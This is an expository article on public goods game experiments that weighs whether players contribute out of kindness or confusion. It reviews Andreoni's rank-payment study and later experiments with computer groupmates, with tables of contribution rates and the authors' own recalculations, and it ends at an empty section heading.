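# Kindness or confusion: why people contribute in public goods experiments

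## The public goods game and why contributions are hard to interpret

In a public goods game, several people each receive some money and decide, privately and at the same time, how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot by a fixed factor and divides it equally among them, so people who put in nothing get as much from it as people who put in everything. Researchers use the game to model goods such as clean air, public health and national defence, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them.

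Experimenters choose the factor so that the group earns most when everyone gives everything, while each member earns most by giving nothing. People still give a good deal, and economists and biologists have disputed why since the 1990s. Some take these contributions as evidence that people care about one another's earnings or about fairness. Others suspect that many players have not understood that giving nothing earns them the most. The dispute was still going in 2024, when Strømland, Koppel and colleagues published *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, a reply to Wang and colleagues' argument that confusion cannot explain cooperation in these games.

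### The game and its payoffs

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), the standard survey of the early experiments, opens with a simple version of the game. Four students get $5 each and can put any part of it in an envelope. The experimenter adds up the contents, doubles the sum and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar contributed therefore returns 50 cents to the student who gave it and gives 50 cents to each of the other three.

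Most later experiments use tokens and two accounts. Each player splits an endowment between a private account, which pays that player alone, and a group account, which pays every member the same fixed return per token. If we count earnings in units of what a kept token is worth, each player gets:

earnings = endowment − own contribution + m × the group's total contribution

Here m is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each group member, including the giver, earns from one token in the group account. Economists call this the linear public goods game because each token earns the same return no matter how many are already in the account.

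The game requires m to be below 1 and m × n to be above 1, where n is the number of players. Moving one token from the private to the group account changes the mover's earnings by m − 1, a loss that does not depend on what anyone else does. Contributing nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, the choice that earns a player most whatever the others do. The same token changes the group's total earnings by m × n − 1, which is a gain.

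Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, put players in groups of five and gave each player 60 tokens per round. A kept token paid one cent, and a token in the group account paid half a cent to each of the five, so m was 0.5 and each contributed token earned the group 2.5 cents. Earnings per round, in cents, were as follows.

| What the five players do | Each giver earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
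|---|---|---|---|
| All give 60 tokens | 150 | – | 750 |
| Four give 60, one gives nothing | 120 | 180 | 660 |
| One gives 60, four give nothing | 30 | 90 | 390 |
| Nobody gives | – | 60 | 300 |

Free riding means contributing nothing while sharing in what others contribute. One free rider among four givers earns 180 cents, instead of the 150 they would earn by giving too, and costs each of the four 30 cents. Keeping all 60 tokens always earns a player 30 cents more than contributing them, even if nobody else gives.

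Experimenters often run the game for ten rounds. If all players are selfish, know this of one another, and know which round is the last, repetition should not change what they do. Nobody has a reason to give in round ten, so nobody can gain in round nine by encouraging gifts in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Ledyard points out that if there is even a small chance that some players are not fully rational, a selfish player may do well to give early on and stop near the end. Andreoni removed this motive by shuffling the groups after every round, so that nobody could build a reputation. In an earlier experiment, which Ledyard also reports, Andreoni had compared shuffled groups with fixed ones. Players gave an average of 20.7 of their 50 tokens in shuffled groups and 16.6 in fixed groups. If giving were mostly an investment in later rounds, the fixed groups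 should have given more.

### What players do

In games played once, players usually contribute between 40 and 60 per cent of their endowment. Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005), in *Can public goods experiments inform policy*, give the same range for the first round of repeated games and an average of about 10 per cent for the last. Andreoni's figure for the tenth round is a little higher, at 15 to 25 per cent. Contributions fall across many payoff settings and many groups of participants, and Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) consider these facts clear but their explanation unclear.

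Players also tend to give more when the return from giving is higher. Ledyard describes an experiment in which Isaac, Walker and Thomas set m at either 0.3 or 0.75 and ran ten rounds. Free riding was the dominant strategy at both values, but players gave on average 26 per cent of their tokens at the lower return and 58 per cent at the higher one. The well-known decline in contributions happened almost entirely at the lower return, where they fell from 43 to 17 per cent, compared with 60 to 57 per cent at the higher one. Ledyard lists only two influences that strongly and reliably raise contributions, a higher MPCR and letting the players talk. The effect of the MPCR may not hold in games played only once, because *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found no significant rise in giving when the return went up.

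### Varieties of kindness

Andreoni used "kindness" to mean any motive for knowingly contributing at a cost to oneself. Several motives fit this definition, and they lead to different behaviour.

A pure altruist cares about what the others earn, valuing each cent they receive at some fraction of a cent of their own. In Andreoni's game, giving a token costs the giver half a cent on balance and earns the other four players two cents in total, so giving is worthwhile for anyone whose fraction is above one quarter. The general threshold is (1 − m) / (m × (n − 1)), which falls as the return m or the group size n grows, so pure altruists should give more in both cases. In this simple model, they should also give the same whether their groupmates are generous or mean, because a token adds the same amount to the others' earnings either way.

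Warm glow is satisfaction from giving itself. In Andreoni's game, a player will contribute if this satisfaction is worth more than half a cent per token, regardless of how many people benefit. A higher m makes giving cheaper for this player too, so a response to m cannot by itself separate warm glow from altruism. A response to group size, with m held fixed, would point to altruism.

Fairness here means a dislike of unequal outcomes. Every member receives the same amount from the group account, so the difference in earnings between two players equals the difference in their contributions. Someone who wants to earn the same as the others should therefore try to match their contributions, but has to guess what those will be because everyone chooses at the same time.

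Reciprocity also leads to matching, because the player wants to repay generous people and stop giving to mean ones. If dice decided what the groupmates gave, a player who cared about equal earnings would still match them, but a reciprocator would have no kindness to repay. In the ordinary game the two motives look alike because both lead players to contribute more when others do, which researchers call conditional cooperation.

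### Varieties of confusion

A confused player contributes because they do not see which choice serves their own aims. Andreoni had several causes in mind, including poor instructions, stakes too small to care about, and an inability to work out the dominant strategy. These lead to different mistakes, so confusion varies as much as kindness does.

The simplest explanation is random error. Ledyard remarks that someone who must choose a number between zero and the whole endowment, without understanding the consequences, will naturally end up somewhere in the middle. A player who picks at random from 0 to 60 tokens gives 30 on average, or 50 per cent, which is the centre of the range that experimenters find in first rounds.

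Other players may mistake the game for an assurance game, in which the best choice is to cooperate if the others do and to hold back if they do not. Someone could read the table above that way, because each player gets 150 cents if everybody gives and only 60 if nobody does, so giving seems right as long as the rest join in. But a player who keeps everything while the rest give gets 180 cents. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested for this kind of misunderstanding by asking whether a player who wants to maximise their own earnings in a single round should let their contribution depend on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, but a selfish player who thinks it is yes will raise and lower contributions with the group, just as a fair-minded player would.

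A player can also believe that their own choice affects what the others choose in the same round. Ledyard reports that the psychologist Robyn Dawes and his colleagues consistently found that people who cooperate expect much more cooperation from others than people who do not. Dawes and his colleagues argued that the choice shapes the expectation, partly because predictions varied more among people who had to choose than among people who only watched. A player could easily go on to think "if I give, people like me will give", and so see the decision as a choice between 150 cents and 60. This reasoning is mistaken if the player thinks that giving causes the others to give, since nobody sees anyone's choice until the round is over. Some philosophers would defend a version in which one's own choice is good evidence of what similar people will do. Giving in order to influence *later* rounds, however,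 can be a sound strategy.

Finally, confused people may copy others. Cotten and colleagues describe "herders", who treat others' contributions as a clue to which choice earns the most. If the last round's average was 40 tokens, a herder would assume that 40 is about right. Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, concluded that confusion is more than noise, because confused players take cues from the numbers in the game's design as well as from other players.

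### Why every mistake looks like generosity

In the standard game, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, and nobody can contribute less than that. As Andreoni put it, "there is only one way a confused subject can err", which is by giving too much. In most experiments, mistakes in both directions roughly cancel in the average. Here, selfish players' mistakes can only raise the average, and the experimenter records them as cooperation.

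Suppose ten players are all entirely selfish. Seven understand the game and give nothing, and three choose at random. The three give 30 of their 60 tokens each on average, so the average contribution across the ten is 9 tokens, or 15 per cent of the endowment. This is the bottom of Andreoni's range for the tenth round. If all ten choose at random, the average is 50 per cent, which is about where play begins. Selfish players could therefore produce both the usual starting level and the usual decline, provided that they gradually worked out the payoffs. Reciprocators who lose patience with free riders could produce the same pattern.

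Patterns in the contributions, like their level, have more than one explanation. Giving that rises with the gifts of others fits fairness and reciprocity, but it also fits herding and the assurance-game mistake. Giving that rises with m fits altruism and warm glow, but it also fits confused players who take a bigger number in the instructions as a hint to give more. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) questioned the usual division of people into fair-minded cooperators and selfish free riders, arguing that people might differ mainly in how well they understand how to maximise income.

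Pure guesswork is easier to rule out than other mistakes. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that contributions did not follow the even spread that random choice would produce, and only 2.8 per cent of participants said that they had not fully understood the task. This is decent evidence against random error but weak evidence against the other mistakes, because a player who has confidently taken the game for an assurance game does not choose at random and would say that they had understood.

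Confusion can also make people look less kind than they are. A committed altruist in Andreoni's game does best by giving all 60 tokens, so can only err by giving too little. A confused altruist and a confused egoist may both give 30, and we cannot tell them apart from their contributions alone, so researchers have had to change the game. Andreoni paid players by their rank within the group to remove the reasons for kindness. Other experimenters have moved the selfish optimum to an interior equilibrium, a point between zero and the full endowment, where selfish players can err in both directions.

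### What depends on the answer

Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe how researchers have read conditional cooperation as a sign of a uniquely human concern for equality that needs its own evolutionary explanation. Biologists have much less to explain if contributions come mostly from self-interested people who are unused to laboratory games and learn as they go. Economists have a related problem with charity. Theories of free riding predict few and small donations, yet Vesterlund, in *Why Do People Give*, reports that 90 per cent of American households gave to nonprofit organisations in 2000, $1,623 on average. Experimenters can use the game to find out which motives lie behind such donations if laboratory giving is kindness, but they can learn little about charity from it if the giving is error.

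How we interpret contributions also matters for policy, because economists use these games to test institutions before anyone sets them up. Ledyard took the evidence to show that appeals to people's better nature have at best a temporary effect, and that designers should look for rules that direct self-interest towards the common good. Someone convinced that most contributors are reciprocators might instead make sure that people see one another give.

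Confusion may also spoil comparisons between groups of people. Cotten and colleagues list one experiment in which men gave more than women, another in which women were more cooperative and a third with no significant difference. They also cite Laury and Taylor, who estimated each participant's altruism from their play in the laboratory and then let them contribute to planting trees in a city. The estimates had little or no relationship to what people gave for the trees. Cotten and colleagues suggest that confused players are part of the reason for such results, though they allow that differences in design and participants could also produce them.

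## Andreoni's experiment on paying players by rank

By paying players by rank, Andreoni removed their reasons to be kind but left them free to make the usual mistakes. If they kept contributing when this could no longer help the group as a whole, confusion would be the most likely explanation. The amount they contributed would then indicate how much of the giving in an ordinary game also comes from confusion.

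### The three conditions

Andreoni recruited 120 people from intermediate economics classes, 40 at a time. He split each batch at random between two rooms and ran a different version of the game in each room. In total, 40 people played each version. Everyone played ten rounds in groups of five, and a computer reassigned the groups every round.

The Regular condition was the ordinary game, with 60 tokens a round. After each round, players got a slip showing the group's total contribution and their own earnings, which they kept.

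In the Rank condition, people played the same game but were paid according to how their earnings ranked within their group of five. Each round, the highest earner received $0.95, and the others received $0.87, $0.80, $0.73 and $0.65 in order. Tied players split the prizes for the places they shared, so three people tied for first got $0.873 each. The prizes always add up to $4.00, so the game is zero-sum, and a player can gain only what the others lose.

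Free riding is still the dominant strategy, because the player who gives least earns the most, so a player who gives nothing always finishes first or ties for first.

The Rank condition removes a well-meaning person's reason to give. In the ordinary game, a pure altruist will give if they value a cent for someone else at more than a quarter of a cent of their own. In the Rank game, the others gain exactly what the giver loses. If all five players keep everything, they tie and get 80 cents each. If one of them gives a single token, that player falls to last place and gets 65 cents, while the other four rise to 83.75 cents each, a total gain of 15 cents. Only someone who cared about the others at least as much as about themselves would make that trade. Reciprocity also fails as a reason to give, because if three players cooperate and two do not, the cooperators take the bottom three prizes.

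Telling people their rank could change their behaviour even without prizes. It might help them notice that giving less earns more, or it might make them think about finishing first instead of helping one another. Andreoni therefore added the RegRank condition, in which players saw the same reports of their rank, such as "Rank 3 tied with 2 others", but were paid in the ordinary way.

RegRank and Rank differ only in how players earn their money, so Andreoni counted the extra giving in RegRank as kindness and the giving in Rank as confusion. Regular and RegRank differ only in that RegRank players are told their rank. Players might give less in RegRank because seeing their rank helped confused players understand the game or made kind players want to win, so Andreoni didn't count this difference as either kindness or confusion.

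The sums of money were similar in all three conditions. Andreoni set the average prize at 80 cents after a pilot run of RegRank, and RegRank players earned 80.07 cents a round in the main experiment. The 30-cent difference between the first and last prizes equals what a player in the ordinary game gains by giving nothing instead of all 60 tokens.

### How much people gave

| Condition | Average contribution, % of endowment | In round 1 | In round 10 | Players giving nothing, %, average round |
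|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 44.1 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 27.75 |
| RegRank | 22.8 | 45.8 | 9.0 | 43.25 |
| Rank | 12.6 | 32.7 | 5.4 | 74.5 |

Rank players gave less than a third as much as Regular players. In round two, more than half of the Rank players gave nothing, a share that the Regular players never reached. In the last round, 37 of the 40 Rank players gave nothing, compared with 18 of the 40 Regular players. If Regular players gave only because they could not follow the instructions, Rank players should have kept giving too, because their instructions were longer.

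Andreoni compared players' average contributions and found that chance was very unlikely to explain either the gap between Regular and RegRank or the gap between RegRank and Rank. The test treats the 40 players as independent, although people in the same room had reacted to one another for ten rounds and each condition filled only two rooms. This makes the finer division into motives less secure, but not the gap between Regular and Rank, which was already 23 points in round one, before anyone had seen what others did.

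### Where "half and half" comes from

Andreoni's best-known finding, that cooperation is about half kindness and half confusion, comes from counting the people who gave anything, whether one token or sixty. In an average round, 28.9 of the 40 Regular players gave something, compared with 22.7 in RegRank and 10.2 in Rank. By Andreoni's reasoning, about 10 of the 29 Regular contributors were confused, 12.5 were kind, and 6 could have been either.

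Andreoni averaged these shares across rounds and got 43 per cent kindness, 33 per cent confusion and 23 per cent unassigned. (Pooling the rounds first gives 43, 35 and 21.) Kindness would account for 43 per cent of cooperation if all the unassigned contributors were confused and 67 per cent if they were all kind, with confusion making up the rest, so "half and half" is a rough summary. Andreoni also tried a stricter definition, which counts people as confused in any round if they contribute in a later one, and got very similar results.

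The breakdown changes if we count tokens instead of people. Andreoni published only the kindness share in tokens, but we can work out the other shares from the average contributions in the table above. Regular players gave 44.1 per cent of their tokens, which is the sum of the 12.6 points that Rank players gave, the 10.2-point difference between RegRank and Rank, and the 21.3-point difference between Regular and RegRank.

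| Share of cooperation in the Regular condition | Counting contributors (Andreoni) | Counting tokens (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 43% | 23% |
| Confusion | 33% | 28% |
| Could be either | 23% | 48% |
| Possible range for kindness | 43–67% | 23–72% |
| Possible range for confusion | 33–57% | 28–77% |

Nearly half of the tokens have no clear motive, so kindness could account for anywhere from less than a quarter to almost three quarters of the money in the group account. The dispute over public goods games is mostly about that money, so the token count is the more relevant one, and it does not specifically support "half and half". Cotten and colleagues later wrote that four of the five studies that measured confusion, including Andreoni's, put it at about half of all contributions. They were right about Andreoni's headline, but the token count is also consistent with much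 lower and much higher figures.

Andreoni mixes up the two motives in *Experiments on Linear Public Goods Games*, a set of lecture slides that puts confusion at about 20 per cent of all money given. In the 1995 data, kindness has the token share closest to that figure, at 20.8 per cent if we average the ten rounds' shares. The share for confusion is at least 27 per cent on the same basis.

The two counts differ so much because many RegRank players kept giving late in the game, but in small amounts. Over the last four rounds, 37 per cent of them gave something, about midway between the 63 per cent in Regular and the 11 per cent in Rank. But RegRank contributors gave about 15 tokens each, compared with about 30 in Regular and nearly 40 among the few remaining contributors in Rank. Andreoni called this a striking puzzle and left it to future work.

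### Round by round

The shares also moved a good deal over the ten rounds. The last column is our own calculation from the average contributions.

| Round | Confusion, % of contributors | Kindness, % of contributors | Either, % of contributors | Either, % of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 31 | −13 | 18 |
| 2 | 54 | 34 | 11 | 24 |
| 3 | 42 | 45 | 12 | 41 |
| 4 | 37 | 43 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 | 27 | 60 | 13 | 52 |
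| 6 | 21 | 57 | 21 | 57 |
| 7 | 21 | 50 | 29 | 69 |
| 8 | 24 | 28 | 48 | 73 |
| 9 | 12 | 35 | 54 | 75 |
| 10 | 14 | 50 | 36 | 66 |

Confusion accounts for 81 per cent of cooperation in round one and 14 per cent in round ten, with most of the fall in the first five rounds. Kindness roughly doubles over those five rounds and then drops, which Andreoni read as a sign of "frustrated attempts at kindness".

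The share in round one is −13 per cent because 36 RegRank players gave something in that round and only 32 Regular players did. This difference is probably chance, since nobody had yet seen a report of their rank, although the RegRank players knew that one was coming. If four people out of forty can move a share by 13 points, we should not read much into the smaller rises and falls from one round to the next.

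Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, argued that Andreoni's design leaves too much unexplained in the second half of the game. They wrote that in rounds six to ten, about 38 per cent of cooperation could come from either motive, and more than half of all contributions are impossible to classify. The 38 per cent counts contributors, while the larger figure is consistent with a count of tokens, about two thirds of which have no assigned motive in those rounds. We therefore cannot tell from Andreoni's data whether giving fell because people stopped being confused or because they stopped being kind. Houser and Kurzban ran their own experiment, with computers as groupmates, partly to answer this question.

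### What the rank reports may have done

The unassigned giving is the amount that disappeared when players saw their ranks, so to classify it as kindness or confusion we would need to know how rank reports affect people. Confused players may learn from the reports which choices earn more money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin found, with 616 participants, that contributions fell faster when players saw their own earnings after each round. But their participants never saw how they ranked, and Andreoni's Regular players already knew their own earnings, so this is only indirect evidence about rank reports.

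Rank reports may instead make kind people competitive. *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments* (Nikiforakis, 2010) used a game in which players could punish one another. Players cooperated significantly less when they learned their peers' earnings than when they learned their peers' contributions, although the incentives were the same.

Some players may care about coming out ahead even when nobody reports their rank. Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, compared games in which giving nothing paid a player best with games in which giving everything did. Players fell short of full contribution in the second kind of game by at least as much as they exceeded zero in the first. Saijo and Nakamura called this spite. When the return m is above 1, holding back a token lowers the player's payoff by m − 1 and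 everyone else's by m, so a player can get ahead of the others by accepting a small loss. Mistakes would also produce this shortfall, because a player in that game can only err by giving too little.

The late behaviour of the RegRank players is weak evidence of kindness. A selfish player who has just understood the game has no reason to keep giving 15 tokens, whereas a generous player who dislikes finishing last might well halve their gift. But a confused player who was gradually working out the best choice could also give 15 tokens before giving less.

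### What paying by rank changes besides kindness

Andreoni's method works only if people are as confused in the Rank condition as in the other two. Andreoni pointed out several ways the Rank condition could overstate confusion. Paying by rank adds a step to the instructions, which may confuse more people. An unusually selfless player may also still give, and would then be counted as confused.

Ties can also weaken the incentive to keep one's tokens. If the other four players give nothing, a player who gives all 60 tokens loses 15 cents in the Rank game and 30 cents in the ordinary one. But giving a single token also costs 15 cents in the Rank game, compared with half a cent in the ordinary one. Rank players therefore had a much stronger reason to avoid small gifts, at least once most of their groupmates had stopped giving.

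Andreoni's method can misclassify players who want equal earnings as confused. Andreoni thought these players would all end up giving nothing, since nobody can give less than zero. That seems plausible late in the game, but in round one, a player who expects the others to give 20 tokens each can earn the same as them only by giving 20 too.

Houser and Kurzban saw one advantage in the zero-sum design. The experimenter pays each group $4.00 whatever the players do, so players can't save the experimenter money by giving or holding back.

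Andreoni's minimum of 43 per cent for kindness already counts every unassigned contributor as confused. Most of these biases also inflate the estimate of confusion, so the true share of kindness could be higher still. But rank pay also removes some kinds of confusion, which inflates the estimate of kindness. For example, a player may mistake the ordinary game for an assurance game because everyone earns 150 cents if all five give everything and only 60 if nobody gives. In the Rank game everyone gets 80 cents in both cases, so that player loses the mistaken reason to give. So does a player who thinks "if I give, people like me will give". Such players would contribute in RegRank and stop in Rank, and Andreoni's method would count them as kind. The 43 per cent is therefore a minimum only if few contributors made these mistakes.

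Rivalry seems a smaller problem for the estimate of kindness. Competing for prizes may well make people less generous, and Buser and Dreber (2016), in *The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes*, found that it can do so even after the competition is over. They had 1,700 online participants move sliders for two minutes and then play an ordinary public goods game with different people. Some earned a fixed amount per slider, while others earned four times as much if they beat three rivals and nothing otherwise. Those who had competed gave significantly less in the public goods game, and so did people whose slider pay had depended on a lottery.

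If rank pay had the same effect on Andreoni's players, it would have stopped willing gifts, which the method correctly counts as kindness. The estimate of kindness would be too high only if rivalry also made confused players think harder about how to win. This is possible, since being paid by rank gives them a good reason to.

Later experiments suggest that the low giving in the Rank condition comes from the particular contest Andreoni set up. In *Exploring Group Cooperation in the Provision of Public Goods*, Zetland (2017) had groups of four divide a fixed sum in proportion to each member's earnings in the game, which avoids the jumps between prizes. Giving was again lower than in any of the experiment's other versions. It was highest when players' pay depended on how they did compared with people in other groups, although giving nothing was still each player's best choice. In *Rank-Based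 Incentives in Team Production*, Ono, Ohtake and Hanaki (2026) found that paying by rank can even raise giving if the highest contributors get the best return.

### The questionnaire after the game

Andreoni made one check for confusion that did not rely on comparing conditions. After the last round, every player read two hypothetical situations like those in the game and said which choice would earn the most. Two people in each condition answered incorrectly.

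In the Regular condition, both of them had contributed in round ten, along with 20 people who answered correctly. Taken at face value, 20 of the 22 remaining contributors knew that giving cost them money. That is 91 per cent, a little above the 50 to 86 per cent that the comparison between conditions gives for kindness in that round. It also suggests that few players still mistook the game for an assurance game by the end, though this is not evidence about the early rounds, when confusion was probably much more common. Some of the 20 may have understood the game only when Andreoni's question about which choice earns the most prompted them to work it out.

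Andreoni suspected that this had happened to one of the three Rank players still contributing in round ten. Another answered incorrectly. The third answered correctly and explained that he had given nothing for the first half of the game, then switched to giving everything to "give others a chance". Andreoni's method counts all three as confused, so one generous person makes up a third of the confusion it measures in the final round.

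## Playing with computers instead of people

Andreoni removed the reasons for kindness by changing how players earned money. Experimenters can also keep the earnings rules the same and replace the other players with computers, which contribute preset amounts and earn nothing. A player who puts a token in the group account then loses money without benefiting anyone else in the group. If people still contribute, confusion is again the most likely explanation.

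Houser and Kurzban used this method to follow up Andreoni's experiment. Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe (2003) independently developed a similar design in *Detecting Other-Regarding Behavior with Virtual Players*.

### How the subtraction works

Some participants play the ordinary game with other people, and others play it with computers. Those who play with people may give out of kindness or confusion, but those who play with computers should give only if they are confused. If both sets of participants are equally confused, then:

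confusion = giving with computers

kindness = giving with people − giving with computers

Unlike Andreoni's method, this one leaves no giving unassigned, because the two conditions are meant to differ only in who the groupmates are.

The subtraction divides up the money people gave, but it doesn't predict what they would give if they understood the game. Suppose a player wants to help the group but can't work out how, and gives 30 of 60 tokens whether the other players are people or computers. The method counts all 30 tokens as confusion. If this player understood the payoffs, they might give all 60 tokens when playing with people and none when playing with computers. So even if half of all giving is confusion, giving would not necessarily halve once everybody understood the game.

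### Three experiments with similar results

Houser and Kurzban recruited 52 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Twenty played in five groups of four people, and the other 32 each played with three computers. Everyone had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and m was 0.5, as in Andreoni's experiment. In each round, the three computers together gave three quarters of what the groups of four people had given on average in that round. For example, the human groups gave 124 tokens on average in round one, so the computers gave 93. Players saw the computers' contribution before making their own, along with a reminder that they couldn't change it.

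Participants who played with people gave 52.8 per cent of their tokens, and those who played with computers gave 28.6 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives Houser and Kurzban's estimate that confusion accounts for 54 per cent of contributions. Participants gave significantly more when playing with people in every round except the second. But only five groups played with people, and the 32 participants who played with computers all came from three later sessions, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two conditions.

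Some participants explained their choices in a questionnaire after the game. One wrote, "I received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange", and another liked the "sure" return. The return from the group account is sure, but a token earns half as much there as it would if kept.

Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe ran a single round with 85 Cornell students from an introductory economics class, all of whom had taken part in experiments before. Players had $12 each and played in groups of 21. Each dollar contributed paid 7 cents to every member, up to a limit of $7 per person. The group therefore did best by giving $100 in total, or $4.76 each, while each player did best by giving nothing. Players gave an average of $2.14 when playing with people and $1.16 when playing with computers, so confusion again accounted for 54 per cent of contributions.

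Cotten and colleagues later split these data by gender. Women gave 92 cents more than men when playing with people and $1.24 more when playing with computers. Subtracting what each group gave with computers from what it gave with people leaves 93 cents of kindness for men and 61 cents for women. With 85 people split four ways, we should not conclude that men are kinder, but the ordinary game alone would have misleadingly made women look kinder.

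In *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Ferraro and Vossler extended the method to a repeated game. They had 160 undergraduates at Georgia State University play 25 rounds in groups of four, again with m at 0.5. Half played with people and half with computers. Players could react to what they saw in earlier rounds, so the experimenters wanted both halves to see the same things.

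They did this by giving each person in the human condition a "twin" in the computer condition. Cotten and colleagues explain the matching with an example group of three people, H1, H2 and H3. H1's twin, V1, plays with two computers, one of which repeats H2's choices and the other H3's. V2 plays with copies of H1 and H3, and V3 with copies of H1 and H2. V1 therefore sees the same contributions as H1 in every round, but knows they come from computers.

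Each player in the computer condition also had a sealed envelope listing the choices their groupmates would make in every round. Players could open it after the game to check that the computers had made those choices. The experimenters explained that the envelope was there to prove they were not deceiving anyone.

Ferraro and Vossler's players gave 32.5 per cent of their tokens when playing with people and 16.8 per cent when playing with computers, so confusion made up 52 per cent of giving with people.

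| Experiment | Players | Rounds | Giving with people | Giving with computers | Confusion, % of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban | 20 with people, 32 with computers | 10 | 52.8% | 28.6% | 54 |
| Ferraro and colleagues | 85 in total | 1 | $2.14 of $12 | $1.16 of $12 | 54 |
| Ferraro and Vossler | 80 with people, 80 with computers | 25 | 32.5% | 16.8% | 52 |

### Why giving falls: learning or copying

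These experimenters agree about the average level of confusion but disagree about how it changes over time. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, giving by players grouped with people fell by 11 points, from 62 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the last. Giving by players grouped with computers fell by 32 points, from 46 to 14 per cent. If confusion declined as fast among players grouped with people, that decline would more than explain the fall in their giving. Houser and Kurzban concluded that giving declines because players come to understand the game, and that kindness hardly declines.

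Taken literally, the paper's subtraction implies that kindness more than doubled, from 16 points in the first round to 37 in the last. This is hard to explain with any of the usual motives. A pure altruist would give the same throughout, a reciprocator would give less as others gave less, and a selfish player who gave to encourage the others would stop in round ten.

The human groups may have been unusual. Houser and Kurzban noted that they were more cooperative than most, and the 51 per cent they gave in the last round is far above the usual figure. But even if their giving had fallen from 62 to 26.5 per cent, the last-round figure in Andreoni's Regular condition, the 32-point drop with computers would still be large enough to explain nine tenths of the decline.

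Ferraro and Vossler concluded instead that confusion persists. In their experiment, people playing with computers also gave less over time, but they still gave 10 per cent of their tokens in round 25. Ferraro and Vossler used a statistical model of giving from round to round, and traced most of the decline to players following the computers' earlier contributions. The computers were repeating the choices of real people, whose giving was falling, so someone who copied them would give less without understanding the game any better. In a questionnaire after the game, 30 per cent of respondents could not say which choice would earn a selfish player the most. If these people did all the giving in round 25, they gave about a third of their tokens on average.

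Copying can't start a decline in contributions, because somebody has to give less first. Cotten and colleagues therefore describe a spiral that begins when some people give less and confused players copy them. Conditional cooperators then see what looks like more free riding and cut their own contributions further.

Cotten and colleagues, who include Ferraro and Vossler, blame the disagreement partly on the unusual human groups in Houser and Kurzban's experiment and partly on two features of its computer condition. One is that players knew the computers' contribution before choosing their own, whereas people in the ordinary game learn what the others gave only afterwards. Houser and Kurzban announced it in advance so that players would not think the computers were reacting to them. But if players use others' contributions as a hint, those in the computer condition could use the current round's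 number, while those in the human condition had only the last round's.

The other feature is that the computers gave an average across all the human groups. People in the human condition saw different things, depending on how generous their groupmates were, while all 32 people who played with computers saw the same numbers. People who all see the average history may give a different amount, on average, from people who see different histories. Because the computer condition had only one history, Houser and Kurzban also could not have detected copying by comparing players within a round. They assumed that confused giving didn't depend on what the group had done, and suspected that any such effect was small. Ferraro and Vossler could test this assumption because their players saw many different histories, and they found that it was wrong.

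Still, copying cannot explain all of Houser and Kurzban's results. The computers' contributions followed those of the human groups and so fell by only about 11 points, while the players' own fell by 32. Houser and Kurzban also mention an earlier version of the experiment in which the computers gave the same amount in every round. The results were very similar, although these players had no falling contributions to copy. Some of them had probably learned that giving did not pay, perhaps more quickly because they knew in advance what the computers would give.

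It is unclear whether participants learn as quickly with people as with computers. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2013), in *Confusion and learning in the voluntary contributions game*, concluded that confusion and learning do not fully explain the decline in contributions. In an earlier comment on Houser and Kurzban, they objected that nobody can test whether confused people behave the same with people as with computers. A confused person may also be a conditional cooperator, for instance, or may copy people more readily than machines. Bayer and colleagues therefore treated Houser and Kurzban's result as an upper bound on how much of the decline comes from falling confusion.

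For a lower bound, they had participants pick numbers without knowing that they were playing a public goods game. The numbers fell by 0.18 a round, compared with 0.44 in the ordinary game, which suggests that learning accounts for 41 per cent of the decline. This may not be a lower bound, because everyone in their experiment started out ignorant, whereas some people in an ordinary game understand it from the start and have nothing to learn.

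### Kindness or strategy

In a repeated game, the difference between contributions with people and with computers includes strategic giving as well as kindness, because giving can't encourage computers to give more when their choices are already fixed. Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe avoided this problem by running a single round, but Houser and Kurzban kept the same groups together for all ten rounds.

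Yamakawa, Okano and Saijo (2015), in *Detecting Motives for Cooperation in Public Goods Experiments*, added a condition to separate strategy from kindness. Participants at two Japanese universities played 20 rounds in pairs, with 24 tokens a round and m at 0.7. In the human condition, they kept the same partner throughout. In the computer condition, the partner was a computer that repeated the choices of someone from the human condition, and players learned all 20 choices before they started. The new condition was the same, except that the experimenters paid the computer's earnings to a real person who sat in the same room but made no decisions, so players could help this person but not influence them.

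Players gave 43.3 per cent of their tokens in the human condition. Yamakawa and colleagues attributed 2 per cent of this giving to confusion, because people gave almost nothing to computers. Another 18 per cent was the extra giving when a real person received the computer's earnings, which they put down to motives such as altruism, warm glow and fairness. The remaining 80 per cent appeared only when the partner was also making choices. The usual method, which subtracts giving to computers from giving to people, would have counted 98 per cent of giving as kindness.

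The 80 per cent includes reciprocity as well as strategy, since a player can't repay someone who has made no choices. But giving in the human condition dropped suddenly in the last round, as we would expect if much of it was strategic.

Strategy probably matters more in pairs, because each player has only one other person to influence. Pure altruism also has less effect in this game, because a pure altruist will give only if they value a cent for their partner at more than 0.43 of a cent of their own. In Houser and Kurzban's groups of four, the threshold is a third of a cent. So the 80 per cent does not apply to larger groups. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, the gap between people and computers was still 37 points in the last round, when strategic players should have stopped giving.

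Yamakawa and colleagues had also tried to remove as much confusion as possible, by using pairs and giving players a table of their earnings for every combination of choices. At the other extreme, Cotten and colleagues found that giving to computers was about 75 per cent of giving to people in an experiment where payoffs changed from one decision to the next. The share therefore depends heavily on how complicated the game is and how experimenters explain it, and is not fixed at "about half".

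### Reasons to give to a computer

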